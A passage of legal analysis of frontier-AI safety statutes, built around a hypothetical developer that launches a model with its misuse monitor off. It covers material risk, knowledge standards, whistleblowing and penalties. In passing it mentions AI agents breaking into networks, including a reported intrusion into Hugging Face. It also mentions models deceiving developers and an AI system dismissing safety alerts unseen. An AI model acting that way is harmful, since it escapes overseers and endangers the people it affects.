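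The final act contains none of these conditions. An attorney general can argue that a weaker link is now enough. But New York replaced the whole article to match California, so the change may be weak evidence of what legislators thought about causation in particular. The final text published by the New York State Senate also preserves a developer's right to argue that another person, entity or factor may be responsible for the harm.

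### When a risk is foreseeable and material

A risk is foreseeable if a reasonable developer could have anticipated it at the time. A danger that researchers discovered only a year after the release would not ordinarily count. But if the company's own tests had pointed to that danger before the release, the risk would be hard to call unforeseeable.

"Material" is the harder word to interpret. It must exclude some risks, or legislators would have had no reason to include it. Almost any capable model has some tiny chance of contributing to a disaster, so a definition that covered every such chance would cover every frontier model. But the word can't require that a disaster be likely either. No sensible reading of a law about catastrophic risk would exclude a model with a 40 percent chance of killing 51 people this year. A material risk must therefore fall somewhere in the wide range between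 negligible and probable.

The standard of proof doesn't narrow what counts as a material risk. Under the preponderance standard, the attorney general has to show that a material risk more likely than not existed, not that a catastrophe was more likely than not to happen. If the evidence convinces a judge that there was a 1 in 200 chance of a catastrophe, and the judge considers 1 in 200 material, she has proved that a material risk existed.

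### "Imminent" catastrophic risk in the federal bill

The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, which the bill defines as a "present or impending catastrophic risk". Requiring an imminent risk sounds like a much higher standard, and a developer would argue that it is, because people normally call a danger imminent when the harm is about to happen.

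The definition requires the risk to be present, and a risk can be present for decades without causing any harm. For example, a house built on a flood plain is at risk of flooding today even if the next flood is 80 years away. Read literally, the bill would let the Secretary act against almost any catastrophic risk that already exists. The developer's best reply is that this reading makes the word "imminent" nearly pointless. I expect courts to take that seriously, though the sponsors could avoid the dispute by specifying when the harm must be expected.

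The bill is clearer about procedure, though it sets no minimum probability for any step. The Secretary could issue a provisional order, lasting up to 45 days, based on a preliminary determination. If the developer asked for a hearing, the Secretary would have to show that "adequate evidence" supported that order. A final order would require a written finding that set out its factual basis. If the Secretary had published methods for judging catastrophic risks, the finding would also have to include a technical assessment that applied them.

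### The model's risk, the added risk and the harm

Suppose a lifeguard leaves her post for an hour on a day when the sea would be dangerous even with her there. Her absence makes no difference if the beach is closed, but it increases the risk to anyone swimming, though whether anyone drowns also depends partly on luck.

Larkfield's model may pose a catastrophic risk even with the monitor running, because it can break into networks on its own. To decide whether the breach raised that risk, a court has to compare the 30 days without the monitor with the same 30 days if Larkfield had kept its promise. If the model already refused nearly every dangerous request, or if another system was monitoring the same traffic, the monitor's absence may have added very little risk.

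The harm was one broken wrist. The injury is some evidence that the model could get out of control, but it doesn't show that the missing monitor made this more likely. The customer had asked for a legitimate security test, which a monitor designed to catch malicious customers might not have flagged. If no one had been hurt, that wouldn't have proved the 30 days were safe either. OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 and caused far less harm than the statutory figures, but it is still reasonable to ask how much more they could have caused.

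SB 53's definition covers the risk from a company's model, not the extra risk that a violation adds. The act's list of incidents that companies must report mentions "materially increased" risk only where a model deceives its developer. The original RAISE Act came closer to the question in Larkfield's case. As Hunton explains, it required companies to report a critical failure of technical or administrative controls if the failure gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". A monitor that didn't run for a month is arguably such a failure.

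### Whether a late report can create the risk

Larkfield also reported its accident 10 days late. The company would say this could not have created a catastrophic risk, because the accident had already happened. Filing the report on time would not have changed the model. The definition covers risks from developing, storing, using or deploying a model, and filing a report with a state office is not one of those activities.

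Larkfield could add that the office couldn't have done much with the form. It would have contained the date, a short description, the reasons the accident qualified and whether the company had been using the model internally. SB 53 doesn't give the office power to shut a model down.

The attorney general would start with the findings in the text archived by AGORA, where the Legislature calls timely reporting "essential" and explains that it lets the government respond effectively. The office can pass a report to federal agencies, which might warn the operators of power stations or hospitals. Suppose thieves had stolen a model's weights, injured a guard on the way out, and were preparing an attack. Ten days without a warning could then allow an attack that would otherwise have failed to succeed. She would also argue that the company was still deploying its other models during those ten days,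 so the risk did arise from deployment, and that failing to report increased it.

Her argument works when the danger is ongoing and someone would have acted on the report. Larkfield's engineers had stopped the model within an hour, so the company probably has the better argument. If they had stopped it for one customer and left it running for thousands of others, the delay would look much worse.

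False paperwork can raise a risk more directly. Larkfield's website told customers that monitoring was in place. A hospital that relied on this might have decided not to pay for its own monitoring, which would have left it with no protection. The attorney general would need evidence that customers relied on the statement.

### What a tenfold increase is worth

Suppose that with its monitor running, Larkfield's model has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing an incident that just exceeds $1 billion in property damage. Without the monitor, the chance is 1 in 1,000. Multiplying each chance by the damage gives the expected loss, meaning the average yearly loss if the same situation were repeated many times:

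- with the monitor: 1/10,000 × $1 billion = $100,000 a year;
- without the monitor: 1/1,000 × $1 billion = $1 million a year.

Operating without the monitor therefore adds $900,000 of expected loss a year. Larkfield did so for only 30 days, which added about $74,000 of expected loss and raised the chance of the incident by roughly 1 in 13,500.

The attorney general and Larkfield would use the same arithmetic but emphasize different points. The attorney general would stress that the risk became ten times larger, that the people who would have borne it had no say, and that averages are little comfort when the bad outcome is a disaster. Larkfield would stress that even without the monitor there was a 99.9 percent chance of no such incident in a full year, and that $74,000 is trivial next to its $2 billion in revenue.

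SB 53 sets no numerical threshold that would settle the dispute. If a court considered a yearly chance of 1 in 20,000 material, the model posed a catastrophic risk even with the monitor on, and the breach increased it. If the threshold were 1 in 5,000, the missing monitor would have turned an acceptable risk into a catastrophic one. If it were 1 in 500, the model would not have posed a catastrophic risk under the statute, even after the tenfold increase.

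The cost of the monitor also doesn't determine whether the risk was material. If monitoring costs $200,000 a year and prevents $900,000 in expected losses, a careful company would pay for it, and that would help prove negligence. But a precaution can be worth buying because it is cheap, even if the risk is too small to be material. The FRONTIER Act does weigh "probability and magnitude" against a model's benefits, but only when defining how well the largest developers must control their risks, and it gives no figure.

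California has no obvious way to add a number without new legislation, and catastrophic risk isn't among the definitions its Department of Technology reviews each year. New York's office may be able to offer more guidance through regulations.

### Evidence that could settle it

Nobody can look up the yearly chance that an AI model will cause a billion-dollar incident. An expert would have to build an estimate from smaller parts. For instance, she might estimate that:

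1. without monitoring, customers would make 10 serious attempts a year to set the model loose on a major target;
2. 1 in 100 of those attempts would succeed;
3. 1 in 100 successful attacks would cause more than $1 billion in damage.

Multiplying these gives a yearly chance of about 1 in 1,000. If the monitor would stop nine of the ten attempts before they began, the chance falls to about 1 in 10,000. The judge can use an estimate like this to see where the two sides disagree.

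Capability tests can help estimate the second number. Testers can put the model in a simulated network, let it attack without supervision and count how often it succeeds. They can repeat the test with the monitor on to measure what the breach changed. But a test can't show how many customers would try such an attack, and a simulated network may be easier to break into than a well-defended one.

If Larkfield kept its server logs, an expert could help estimate the first number by searching the 30 unmonitored days for attempts the monitor would have flagged. Finding none would help Larkfield, although a month without such attempts doesn't rule out a rare event.

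The third number is the least reliable, because so few attacks have caused that much damage. Experts would have to estimate it from the worst cyberattacks so far and from what the model could reach. Two honest experts could easily differ by a factor of ten. If the true chances were 1 in 1,000 with the monitor and 1 in 100 without it, the breach would add $9 million of expected loss a year instead of $900,000.

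A judge may therefore give more weight to the company's own thresholds. SB 53 requires a large developer's framework to describe how it sets and assesses thresholds for capabilities that "could pose a catastrophic risk". Because Larkfield rated its model high-risk in cybersecurity and chose monitoring as a safeguard, it would have trouble arguing in court that the danger was negligible and the safeguard unimportant.

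But a high rating isn't an admission that the risk was material, because "could pose" is a lower standard and a company may apply a label as a precaution, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.3-Codex. If courts treated every cautious rating as proof of catastrophic risk, developers would have a reason to rate their models less cautiously. The rating also wouldn't show how much risk the missing monitor added.

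The best evidence would be an estimate that Larkfield made before the release. If a safety engineer had written in February that launching without monitoring would make a major attack ten times more likely, the attorney general could use the company's own number. Larkfield could still argue that the original risk was so small that a tenfold increase left it small, but it could hardly claim that her expert invented the estimate for the trial.

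## Proving that the company knew

A safety engineer's warning in February would also show that somebody at Larkfield knew the monitor wouldn't be ready. California's attorney general can win without such evidence, but a judge will probably consider the violation more severe if the company knew the monitor was off than if it thought the monitor was on. Some drafts of such laws would tie the size of the penalty directly to what the company knew.

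Knowledge also matters in applying the federal bill's ban on knowingly inaccurate statements and, because SB 53 doesn't define discovery, in deciding when California's 15-day reporting period began. Courts have long argued over such words in cases about guns, deep fryers and prescription drugs, and a judge in an AI case would probably start with those cases.

### Knowing the facts without knowing the law

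Suppose Moss, Larkfield's head of engineering, approves the release on 1 March. A colleague has told him that the monitor isn't running, but he has never heard of SB 53.

Ignorance of the law probably doesn't help the company. Section 7 of California's Penal Code defines "knowingly" as knowledge of the facts that bring an act within the statute, and it doesn't require "any knowledge of the unlawfulness" of the act. In *People v. Daniels*, a case about possessing a machine gun, a state court explained that the owner had to know his gun was a machine gun but didn't have to know that the law banned it.

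In a later case, *People v. Calban*, the court applied the same definition to false affidavits under the state's Elections Code and held that a knowledge requirement doesn't also require any specific intent. By that reasoning, a Larkfield employee who writes that monitoring is in place, knowing that it isn't, makes a knowing false statement even if she only wants to finish the report. Section 7 governs crimes, so it would guide a court in a civil case but not bind it.

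Federal courts read the word in the same way. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Bryan v. United States* (1998) concerned a man who sold pistols without a license. He had other people buy the guns for him and promised them he would file off the serial numbers. The statute punished some firearms offenses if committed "knowingly" but unlicensed dealing only if committed "willfully". The Court explained that "knowingly" requires knowledge of the facts, while "willfully" also requires knowledge that the conduct is unlawful. The dealer's precautions were enough to show that he knew he was breaking some law, and he didn't have to know about the licensing rule.

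Moss acts knowingly on 1 March because he knows the monitor is off. He acts willfully only if he also realizes that launching with it off is illegal. An email in which he asks colleagues to keep the delay from the legal department would be good evidence that he realized this, even if he couldn't name the statute.

Larkfield might argue that a knowing violation requires proof that it knew the specific legal duty. The Supreme Court has required such proof in some tax and currency cases, because those statutes are technical and can catch people doing things that seem innocent. A law about frontier AI frameworks is certainly technical. The argument has some appeal when a company misses the 30-day deadline for explaining an amendment, but it's much weaker when the company breaks a promise that it wrote itself. Those cases also depended on the word "willfully". Legislators who want "knowingly"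 to require more can write that into the law, since the ordinary meaning applies "unless the text of the statute dictates a different result", a line from *Bryan* that the Fifth Circuit quoted in a weapons-smuggling case.

### High probability and willful blindness

Now suppose that nobody has told Moss anything. On 26 February he sees a schedule showing another month of work on the monitor, and three days later he approves the release without asking about that work.

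The American Law Institute's Model Penal Code, which many states have used as a template for their criminal laws, sets a stricter standard for knowing a result than for knowing an existing fact. Under section 2.02, a person knows that his conduct will cause a result if he is aware that the result is practically certain. He knows an existing fact, such as that a monitor isn't running, if he is aware of a high probability that it is true, unless he actually believes it isn't. By this definition, Moss knew that the monitor was off unless he believed that the team had finished early.

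The federal test for willful blindness also requires that the defendant took deliberate steps to avoid learning the fact. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S. A.* (2011), a Hong Kong manufacturer, Pentalpha, had copied a rival's cool-to-the-touch deep fryer for the American market. It bought the rival's fryer in Hong Kong, where products usually don't carry American patent markings, and hired a lawyer to check for patents without telling him that it had copied the design. The lawyer missed the rival's patent.

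The Court held that Pentalpha could be liable for encouraging others to infringe a patent only if it knew of the infringement, but that willful blindness counts as knowledge. A defendant is willfully blind if he believes there is a high probability that a fact exists and takes deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. Withholding information from the lawyer was such a step, and the Court saw no reason for it except to let the company deny knowledge later. The Congressional Research Service's *Intent Standard for Induced Patent Infringement* (2011) notes that the Court had never held that willful blindness could substitute for actual knowledge before this case.

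Moss isn't willfully blind if he merely fails to ask. The lower court in the fryer case thought deliberate indifference to a known risk was enough, but the Supreme Court disagreed. If Moss cancels the final status meeting because he expects to hear that the monitor isn't ready, however, he has taken a deliberate step, and that could decide whether the company pays the penalty for a knowing breach.

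Justice Anthony Kennedy, dissenting from the fryer decision, argued that willful blindness isn't knowledge, since a person can think something highly probable and still conclude that it isn't true, and that judges shouldn't extend a statute by analogy. He also doubted that avoiding the truth is always as bad as knowing it, and thought that elected legislators should decide that question. A developer could make the same argument about any AI law that used the word "knowingly" without defining it. The legislature could end the dispute by stating in the law whether willful blindness counts as knowledge.

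### When the promise is ambiguous

Moss may know every fact about the monitor and still say he didn't think the company had broken its promise. Larkfield's framework requires monitoring from the day of "release". If the company had called March a "preview", though any paying customer could use the model, Moss might argue that a preview isn't a release.

The Supreme Court considered a similar argument in a case about drug prices. The False Claims Act penalizes anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for payment to the federal government. Two pharmacy chains had to charge government health programs no more than their "usual and customary" prices. Whistleblowers accused them of reporting their full prices even though, for many drugs, most cash customers got a discount. The whistleblowers presented evidence that one of the chains, Safeway, charged $10 in 94 percent of its cash sales of a 90-day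 supply of one cholesterol drug, while reporting prices as high as $108.

A lower court ruled for the chains because "usual and customary" could reasonably mean the full price. On that reading, it held, they couldn't have acted knowingly, whatever they believed. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected that reasoning in *United States ex rel. Schutte v. Supervalu Inc.* (2023). The test was what the chains believed when they submitted the claims, and the ambiguity of the phrase was not enough to prove an honest mistake.

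The opinion gives the example of a law that pays only for "customary" medical tests. Some doctors might honestly misunderstand the word, while others might understand it correctly and send inaccurate bills anyway. The Justice Department attached the opinion to the United States' *Notice of Supplemental Authority* (2023), which it filed in a lawsuit against the insurer Cigna. Cigna had argued that the billing rules it faced were ambiguous too.

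If Larkfield's managers honestly thought that a preview wasn't a release, they didn't know they were breaking the promise. If the company's policy director wrote on 26 February that the preview was obviously a release but that outsiders would have trouble proving it, the managers did know, even though the word "release" is equally vague in both cases. Larkfield's lawyers also couldn't defend the company with a reading that nobody had thought of until the lawsuit. Under the same approach, OpenAI's case over GPT-5.3-Codex would depend on how its staff read the "ambiguous" wording of the Preparedness Framework before the launch.

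The pharmacy decision is a limited guide because the False Claims Act defines "knowingly" to include deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth, and an AI law might not. A court could adopt the decision's focus on what people actually believed without adopting the rest of that definition.

### Knowledge that the law presumes

Some civil statutes go further and also count constructive knowledge, meaning what a careful person would have known. The Consumer Product Safety Act penalizes companies that knowingly break product safety rules. Under the U.S. Code's *§ 2069. Civil penalties*, a company acts knowingly if it has actual knowledge, or if a reasonable person in its circumstances would have had the knowledge, including anything that "due care" would have uncovered.

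In 2011, Black & Decker agreed to pay $960,000 after the federal Consumer Product Safety Commission alleged that it "knowingly failed to report" safety defects in a weed trimmer, according to an article on Mondaq. The Commission could have won under the statute by showing that a reasonable company would have noticed the problem, even if no executive had deliberately hidden it. The case settled, so no court decided what Black & Decker knew.

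Even this statute doesn't use constructive knowledge everywhere. Under one of its rules, each defective product can count as a separate offense. For some violations, that rule doesn't apply to sellers that aren't manufacturers, private labelers or distributors, unless they had actual knowledge or a notice from the Commission. Congress evidently thought these sellers deserved more protection from multiplied penalties than manufacturers did.

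The definitions give different results for Moss's approval on 1 March:

| What Moss knew or did | Actual knowledge only | Willful blindness also counts | False Claims Act definition | Consumer Product Safety Act definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A colleague told him the monitor was off | Knowing | Knowing | Knowing | Knowing |
| He thought it was very probably off and cancelled the meeting to avoid hearing so | Doubtful | Knowing | Knowing | Knowing |
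| He saw a substantial risk that it was off and launched without asking | Not knowing | Not knowing | Knowing | Probably knowing |
| He never thought about it, though a careful manager would have checked | Not knowing | Not knowing | Probably not knowing | Knowing |
| He checked carefully, and a faulty dashboard misled him | Not knowing | Not knowing | Not knowing | Not knowing |

Legislators most need to decide whether Moss's failure to think about the monitor counts as knowledge. If it does, the law punishes carelessness with the penalty meant for deliberate wrongdoing, but excluding it could let a company pay less because its managers never asked basic questions.

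### What the company has to know

A definition of knowledge still leaves open what the company has to know. The easiest thing to prove is that the company knew the monitor was missing, since anyone who looked at the right server would have seen that it wasn't running.

The attorney general wouldn't need to prove that Moss knew every detail. In *People v. King* (2006), the Supreme Court of California considered a law against short-barreled rifles, which covered a rifle altered to less than 26 inches overall. The prosecution had to prove that the owner knew the rifle was short, but not that he knew its exact length. Similarly, Moss would know about the missing monitor even if he thought the fix would take ten days instead of 30.

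The framework's promise is harder to classify as fact or law. Launching an unmonitored model breaks the framework only because the framework promises monitoring, so a court might treat the promise as one of the facts that make the launch a breach. Moss would then need to have known about the promise for the violation to be knowing. The attorney general would answer that the framework works like a law within the company, and that ignorance of a law is no excuse. Larkfield would respond that the framework is a document on a website, not a law like SB 53.

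Larkfield probably has the better reading, but it may not gain much from it. The company wrote the framework, published it and had to review it at least once a year. Somebody at Larkfield knew what the framework promised, but that person may not have been Moss.

The standard is hardest to meet if it requires the company to have known about the risk. A law might, for example, increase the penalty for "a knowing violation that creates a material risk of catastrophe". The word "knowing" clearly applies to the violation, but it is unclear whether it also applies to the risk.

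A statute can require knowledge of both an act and its likely harm. Under a California initiative passed in 1986, certain government employees must disclose illegal discharges of hazardous waste. The California Attorney General concluded in an opinion that this duty applies to an employee who has information about the discharge and knows that it is likely to cause substantial injury to public health or safety. An employee who knew about the discharge but thought it was harmless would have no duty to disclose.

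Suppose Moss knew the monitor was off but believed that the model's other safeguards would stop every attack. If the law required only knowledge of the violation, the attorney general could prove the risk through experts, and Larkfield would pay the higher penalty. If the law also required knowledge of the risk, Moss's belief would protect Larkfield, at least from that penalty.

Knowing about a risk is much easier than knowing that a disaster will follow. Nobody at Larkfield was practically certain that a month without monitoring would kill anyone, and a law that required such certainty would almost never apply. A person who knows of a serious risk and goes ahead anyway is usually reckless, so requiring knowledge of the risk would in practice be close to requiring recklessness.

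An article on Mondaq about generative AI and criminal law argues that developers could be shielded when a crime requires knowledge, because they may not foresee what their models will do. That argument could help Larkfield dispute that it knew about the risk, but it wouldn't help with the monitor, because anyone who had seen the schedule could have predicted the monitor's absence.

### How a company knows anything

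A company has no mind, so courts attribute its employees' knowledge to it, which lawyers call imputation. Courts generally impute what employees learn about matters within their jobs.

If the engineer who runs the monitor knows on 1 March that it's off, Larkfield counts as knowing too, even if she is the team's most junior member and tells nobody. If a cafeteria chef overhears two engineers complaining about the monitor, his knowledge probably doesn't count as Larkfield's, because the monitor has nothing to do with his job. Courts also make an exception for an employee who acts entirely against the company, such as a spy who disables the monitor to help a competitor. The exception usually doesn't cover an engineer who hides the delay to protect her bonus, because the company also benefits from launching on time.

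Imputation makes knowledge fairly easy to prove when one employee knows all the relevant facts. But large companies divide up the work, so those facts may be spread across teams. At an AI developer, an engineer who runs servers might know only that a model's monitor is off, a tester only that the model has a high-risk rating, and a policy analyst only that the framework requires monitoring for such models.

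### Adding up what different employees knew

Two federal appeals courts have treated this problem differently. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a customer repeatedly withdrew more than $10,000 in cash by presenting several checks at once, each for less than $10,000. Federal law required the bank to report cash withdrawals above $10,000, but the bank didn't report these. The trial judge told the jury to add together what all the employees knew within the scope of their jobs, so if one employee knew part of the reporting rule and another knew a different part, the bank knew both.

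The First Circuit approved that instruction, reasoning that companies divide knowledge into small pieces and shouldn't escape responsibility because they are organized that way. But the crime also required willfulness, and the court relied on other evidence for that, including the bank's flagrant indifference to its duties. The case therefore supports combining employees' knowledge more clearly than combining their bad intentions.

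In *United States v. Science Applications International Corp.* (2010), the D.C. Circuit reached the opposite conclusion. The company had advised the Nuclear Regulatory Commission under contracts that required it to avoid conflicts of interest. The government alleged that it had such conflicts and knowingly made false claims for payment under the contracts. The trial judge let the jury combine what different employees knew. The appeals court threw out the False Claims Act verdict, holding that this method would impose liability for a loose kind of constructive knowledge that Congress hadn't adopted. The act already covered a company that deliberately or recklessly kept itself ignorant.

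Under the bank decision, Larkfield knew that it was breaking its framework, because its engineer, tester and analyst together held all the necessary facts. Under the contractor decision, it didn't know unless at least one person knew enough of those facts. The analysis would be different if a manager had set up the teams so that they couldn't share what they knew.

The dispute could also decide whether Larkfield's incident report was late. Suppose an engineer learned on 10 March that the model had broken into a supplier's network but knew nothing of any injury. On 12 March a customer-support worker read an email about the broken wrist and assumed it was an ordinary factory accident. SB 53 requires a report when loss of control causes an injury, and neither employee knew about both the break-in and the injury until they spoke on 20 March. If a court combines what they knew, Larkfield discovered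 the incident on 12 March, and its report was due on 27 March and filed eight days late. Otherwise, the report was due on 4 April and Larkfield filed on time.

The attorney general would argue that the bank case is closer because it involved a duty to report that fell on the institution as a whole. Larkfield would reply that the contractor case is more recent, concerns civil penalties, and gives effect to the word "knowingly." Neither decision binds a California state court.

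It is fair to give a company that gains efficiency from dividing its work some responsibility for putting together what its employees know. But three employees who each know one harmless fact haven't chosen to break a rule. If a court combines their knowledge and calls the result a knowing violation, it punishes the company for bad communication, which is a form of carelessness.

Section 2332 of California's Civil Code could supply a compromise. It treats a company as having notice of what an employee learns and should, with ordinary care, pass on. A court could therefore ask whether each employee should have told someone who could connect the facts. The engineer probably should have told whoever approved the launch that the monitor was off, but the support worker may have had no reason to report what looked like an ordinary accident. The section concerns notice, which is easier to prove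 than knowledge, so it fits the reporting deadline better than a higher penalty for knowing violations.

### Test results and internal messages

Kennedy observed in his dissent that a jury has no direct access to a defendant's mind and often has to infer knowledge from conduct. Most of the evidence in a case like this would come from the company's own computers, including Moss's messages, which a judge would read to find out what he believed.

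Evidence of knowledge is strongest when it shows what someone knew before the breach. A message on 27 February that the monitor won't be ready, with a thumbs-up from Moss, is excellent evidence. The same message in a channel with 600 members is much weaker if nothing shows that Moss opened it. A message on 2 April in which he admits that everyone should have known is weaker still, because it describes what he thought after the breach.

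Trying to hide something can be strong evidence of knowledge. The pistol dealer's plan to remove serial numbers helped prove that he knew he was breaking the law, and the whistleblowers in the pharmacy case alleged that the chains had tried to hide the discounts from regulators. If Moss told an engineer to remove "monitor offline" from a slide before the board saw it, a judge could reasonably infer that he understood why the board would care.

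Some innocent behavior looks similar. Engineers exaggerate, joke and write down worries that turn out to be wrong. "We're going to get hacked on day one" might be a sober warning or a complaint at the end of a long week. A judge would need to see what the writer did next.

Test results raise a different problem, because people can know a result and disagree about what it means. Suppose Larkfield's testers let the model attack a simulated electricity company 20 times in February, and it broke in three times. The company knew that result as soon as the testers recorded it. But the testers may have thought the simulation was far easier to break into than a real network, in which case they didn't know that the model could break into a real electricity company. The attorney general would ask what led them to that conclusion, and whether anyone had written it down before the launch.

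### Alerts that nobody read

On the night of the release, Larkfield's software detects that the monitor isn't running. It sends an alert to a mailbox, but nobody opens the message for 30 days.

Under a test of actual knowledge, the alert alone probably isn't enough. Courts impute to a company what its employees know, and no employee knew about this alert, even though the information was on Larkfield's computers. The attorney general would have a much easier case under the Consumer Product Safety Act's definition, because due care surely includes reading alerts about a dangerous model.

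The Uniform Commercial Code, which governs sales and many other business transactions across the United States, has a more precise rule. It treats an organization as having information from the time the information would have reached the right person if the organization had used due diligence. Due diligence means keeping and following reasonable routines for passing on significant information. The rule wouldn't apply directly to SB 53, but a court could use the same idea to decide when Larkfield "discovered" an incident. The court could treat an alert as discovered a day or two after a competent team would have read it.

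The reason nobody read the alert also matters. If Moss muted the mailbox because he expected it to confirm that the monitor was off, he was willfully blind. If he muted it because the system was producing 4,000 alerts a day, the case is harder. Suppose two of each day's 4,000 alerts are real. Each alert then has a 1 in 2,000 chance of being real, so Moss has no reason to think that any particular one probably is. But over 30 days his team will ignore about 60 real alerts, so he can be almost certain that the company is missing something important without knowing what it is.

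That looks more like recklessness than knowledge that the monitor was off, especially if a colleague had suggested a simple filter that would have removed most of the false alarms. Larkfield could lose on this point if the law treated recklessness as knowledge, but it would probably win if the law required actual knowledge or willful blindness.

A company might also assign an AI system to read the alerts. If that system dismissed the warning as a false alarm, no human would know about it. Courts haven't settled whether software can acquire knowledge for the company that uses it, and the answer would matter more as developers let their models handle more of the work. If it can't, a company could reduce what it "knows" by having software read warnings instead of people.

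### How whistleblowers and audits supply proof

An employee who tells a manager about a breach makes it much harder for the company to deny knowledge later. SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents when they disclose a violation of the act, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. They need reasonable cause to believe what they report, and they can report it to the attorney general, a federal authority, their own manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. Other employees, such as a salesperson who notices that the monitor is off, have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

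A large developer must also provide an anonymous internal channel for employees' reports. The text archived by AGORA requires the company to send the employee who made a report a monthly update on its investigation and any action it has taken. At least once a quarter, the company must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors. If a report accuses one of them of wrongdoing, the company doesn't have to share it with that person.

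Suppose an engineer uses the channel on 3 March to report that the monitor is off. The staff who receive her report now know about the allegation, and so does Larkfield. An investigator who checks the server will know that the allegation is true. By early April the company owes her an update, which becomes another dated record of what Larkfield had learned.

The quarterly schedule is less useful for proving what the directors knew. If they next receive reports on 31 March, they learn about the monitor on the day it starts working. The attorney general could show that Larkfield knew in early March, but she would need other evidence that the directors did. If the breach lasted a year, however, the directors would have received several reports before it ended.

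A whistleblower's report proves only that somebody made an allegation, and the company might have investigated it honestly and concluded that it was wrong. But if Larkfield never opened an investigation, the attorney general could argue that it was willfully blind, since the engineer had told it exactly where to look. Evidence of retaliation would also help the attorney general. If Moss fired the engineer on 5 March and mentioned her report, he could hardly claim that he hadn't read it.

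Without this protection, the employees with the best evidence would have the strongest reason to stay quiet. SB 53 bars contracts that prevent protected disclosures and requires companies to tell the relevant employees about their rights. A court can order temporary relief while a retaliation case continues, and must consider whether the company's conduct might frighten other employees into silence.

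Audits supply a different kind of evidence. When Illinois's audit duty begins in 2028, a developer will know about a broken promise from the day it receives an auditor's report of it. The report may not prove what the company knew earlier, but it will make a second violation very hard to excuse.

In *Bryan v. United States*, the Supreme Court described earlier cases in which courts found that licensed gun dealers had willfully broken the rules. In one, federal inspectors had visited a dealer, pointed out his violations, given him a copy of the regulations and explained them. He couldn't plausibly say afterward that he didn't know his obligations. A frontier AI developer that ignored an audit would have much the same difficulty claiming ignorance.

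### Why require knowledge at all

A knowledge requirement protects people who make honest mistakes. Larkfield may run hundreds of safeguards, and some will fail however careful its engineers are. A large penalty can deter a manager from launching when he knows a monitor is off, but it can't make him fix a fault that nobody could have found.

The knowing-violation standard might also encourage candor. If every broken promise brings the maximum penalty, a developer has another reason to keep its framework short and vague. A company that faces the maximum only for knowing violations can promise more with less risk. Its engineers may also feel freer to tell one another about problems, though that may change once lawyers remind them that their messages could prove knowledge.

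The main weakness of the rule is that it gives companies a reason to know less, because they can face the highest penalty only for what they knew.

Invented numbers make the incentive easier to see. Suppose a monitor has a 1 in 5 chance of a hidden fault. A full check costs $10,000, and repairing a fault would cost $300,000, mostly because of the delay. If the company launches with a fault, the state has a 1 in 2 chance of finding out, and the penalty is $1 million. A company that cares only about money would compare these average costs:

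- check the monitor and repair any fault: $10,000 + (1/5 × $300,000) = $70,000;
- skip the check, if the law penalizes every breach: 1/5 × 1/2 × $1 million = $100,000;
- skip the check, if the law penalizes only knowing breaches: $0.

Checking is cheaper than staying ignorant if the law penalizes every breach, but if it penalizes only knowing breaches, the company saves $70,000 by not checking. Real companies also worry about their reputations and about hurting people, so many would check anyway, and the law matters most for those that wouldn't.

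Willful blindness partly solves the problem of proving knowledge. It works against a company that sees an alarming early result and cancels the remaining tests. It is much less effective against a company that never tested at all. That company has been more careless, but it has a better defense because it may have no particular reason to think anything is wrong.

Legislators could instead set a lower penalty for unknowing breaches, which would keep some of the protection for honest mistakes. But if the penalty is too low, skipping the check will still be cheaper. With the numbers above, a $100,000 penalty would make skipping the check cost only $10,000 on average, far less than the $70,000 cost of checking. The penalty would have to exceed $700,000 before checking became cheaper, and the discount for honest mistakes would then be rather small.

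A duty to test avoids that problem, because the state can penalize the company for not testing. Suppose the law added a $200,000 penalty for skipping the test, and the state had a 1 in 2 chance of finding out. Skipping it would then cost the company $100,000 on average, even if it paid nothing for an unknowing breach. The attorney general would also have an easier case, because she would need to show only that the company had a duty to run the test and didn't run it.

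### Getting companies to look for their own breaches

In *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (1997), the law professors Jennifer Arlen and Reinier Kraakman studied a closely related problem, which is how the law can get companies to monitor their employees, investigate suspicious conduct and report what they find. They showed that penalizing a company for every violation, regardless of what it knew, can discourage these efforts. A company that investigates creates evidence and makes the government more likely to discover the violation, so it may pay more in penalties than a company that does not investigate.

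Suppose an engineer finds on 14 March that Larkfield's monitor has been off for two weeks. SB 53 doesn't require the company to report that breach unless a reportable incident has also occurred. If Larkfield fixes the monitor without reporting the breach, the state has a 1 in 4 chance of finding out and imposing a $1 million penalty, so the expected penalty is $250,000. If Larkfield reports the breach and the penalty stays the same, it pays $1 million for certain. Reporting would make financial sense only if it cut the penalty below $250,000.

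Arlen and Kraakman therefore favored a combination of penalties. A company that polices itself properly still pays something when an employee breaks the law, so it bears some of the cost of the harm its business causes. A company that fails to monitor, investigate or report pays considerably more. Under this rule, Larkfield's penalty would depend on what it did to discover the problem and what it did afterward, as well as on what Moss knew on 1 March.

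Their analysis also suggests that a penalty based on knowledge alone could discourage companies from looking for faults. Once the engineer finds the fault on 14 March, each further day without monitoring is a knowing violation. If the repair would take two more weeks and shutting down the model would be expensive, a manager might prefer that the engineer had never looked. A court could reduce the incentive not to look by giving substantial credit to a company that investigates promptly and restricts the model until the monitor works.

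The combined approach fits SB 53 reasonably well, because a judge can consider knowledge, testing and self-reporting when deciding how severe a breach was. But a developer whose framework promises very few tests might not violate anything by staying ignorant.

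## Calculating the civil penalty

In July 2025, California's legislators drafted a penalty scale for SB 53 under which the findings on knowledge and risk would have determined the maximum penalty. They later replaced the scale with a single maximum of $1 million per violation and left the judge to choose the amount within that limit.

### The draft that combined knowledge and risk

The 8 July version of the bill would have set one penalty ceiling for ordinary violations and another for "willful or reckless" ones, but it left the amounts blank. *SB 53* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing on 16 July, contains the amendments that filled them in. The Assembly amended the bill on 17 July, according to FastDemocracy.

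| | No material risk of death, serious physical injury or catastrophe | Material risk of at least one of these |
|---|---|---|
| Unknowing violation | Up to $10,000 | Up to $100,000 |
| Knowing violation | Up to $100,000 | Up to $1 million; up to $10 million for a repeat |

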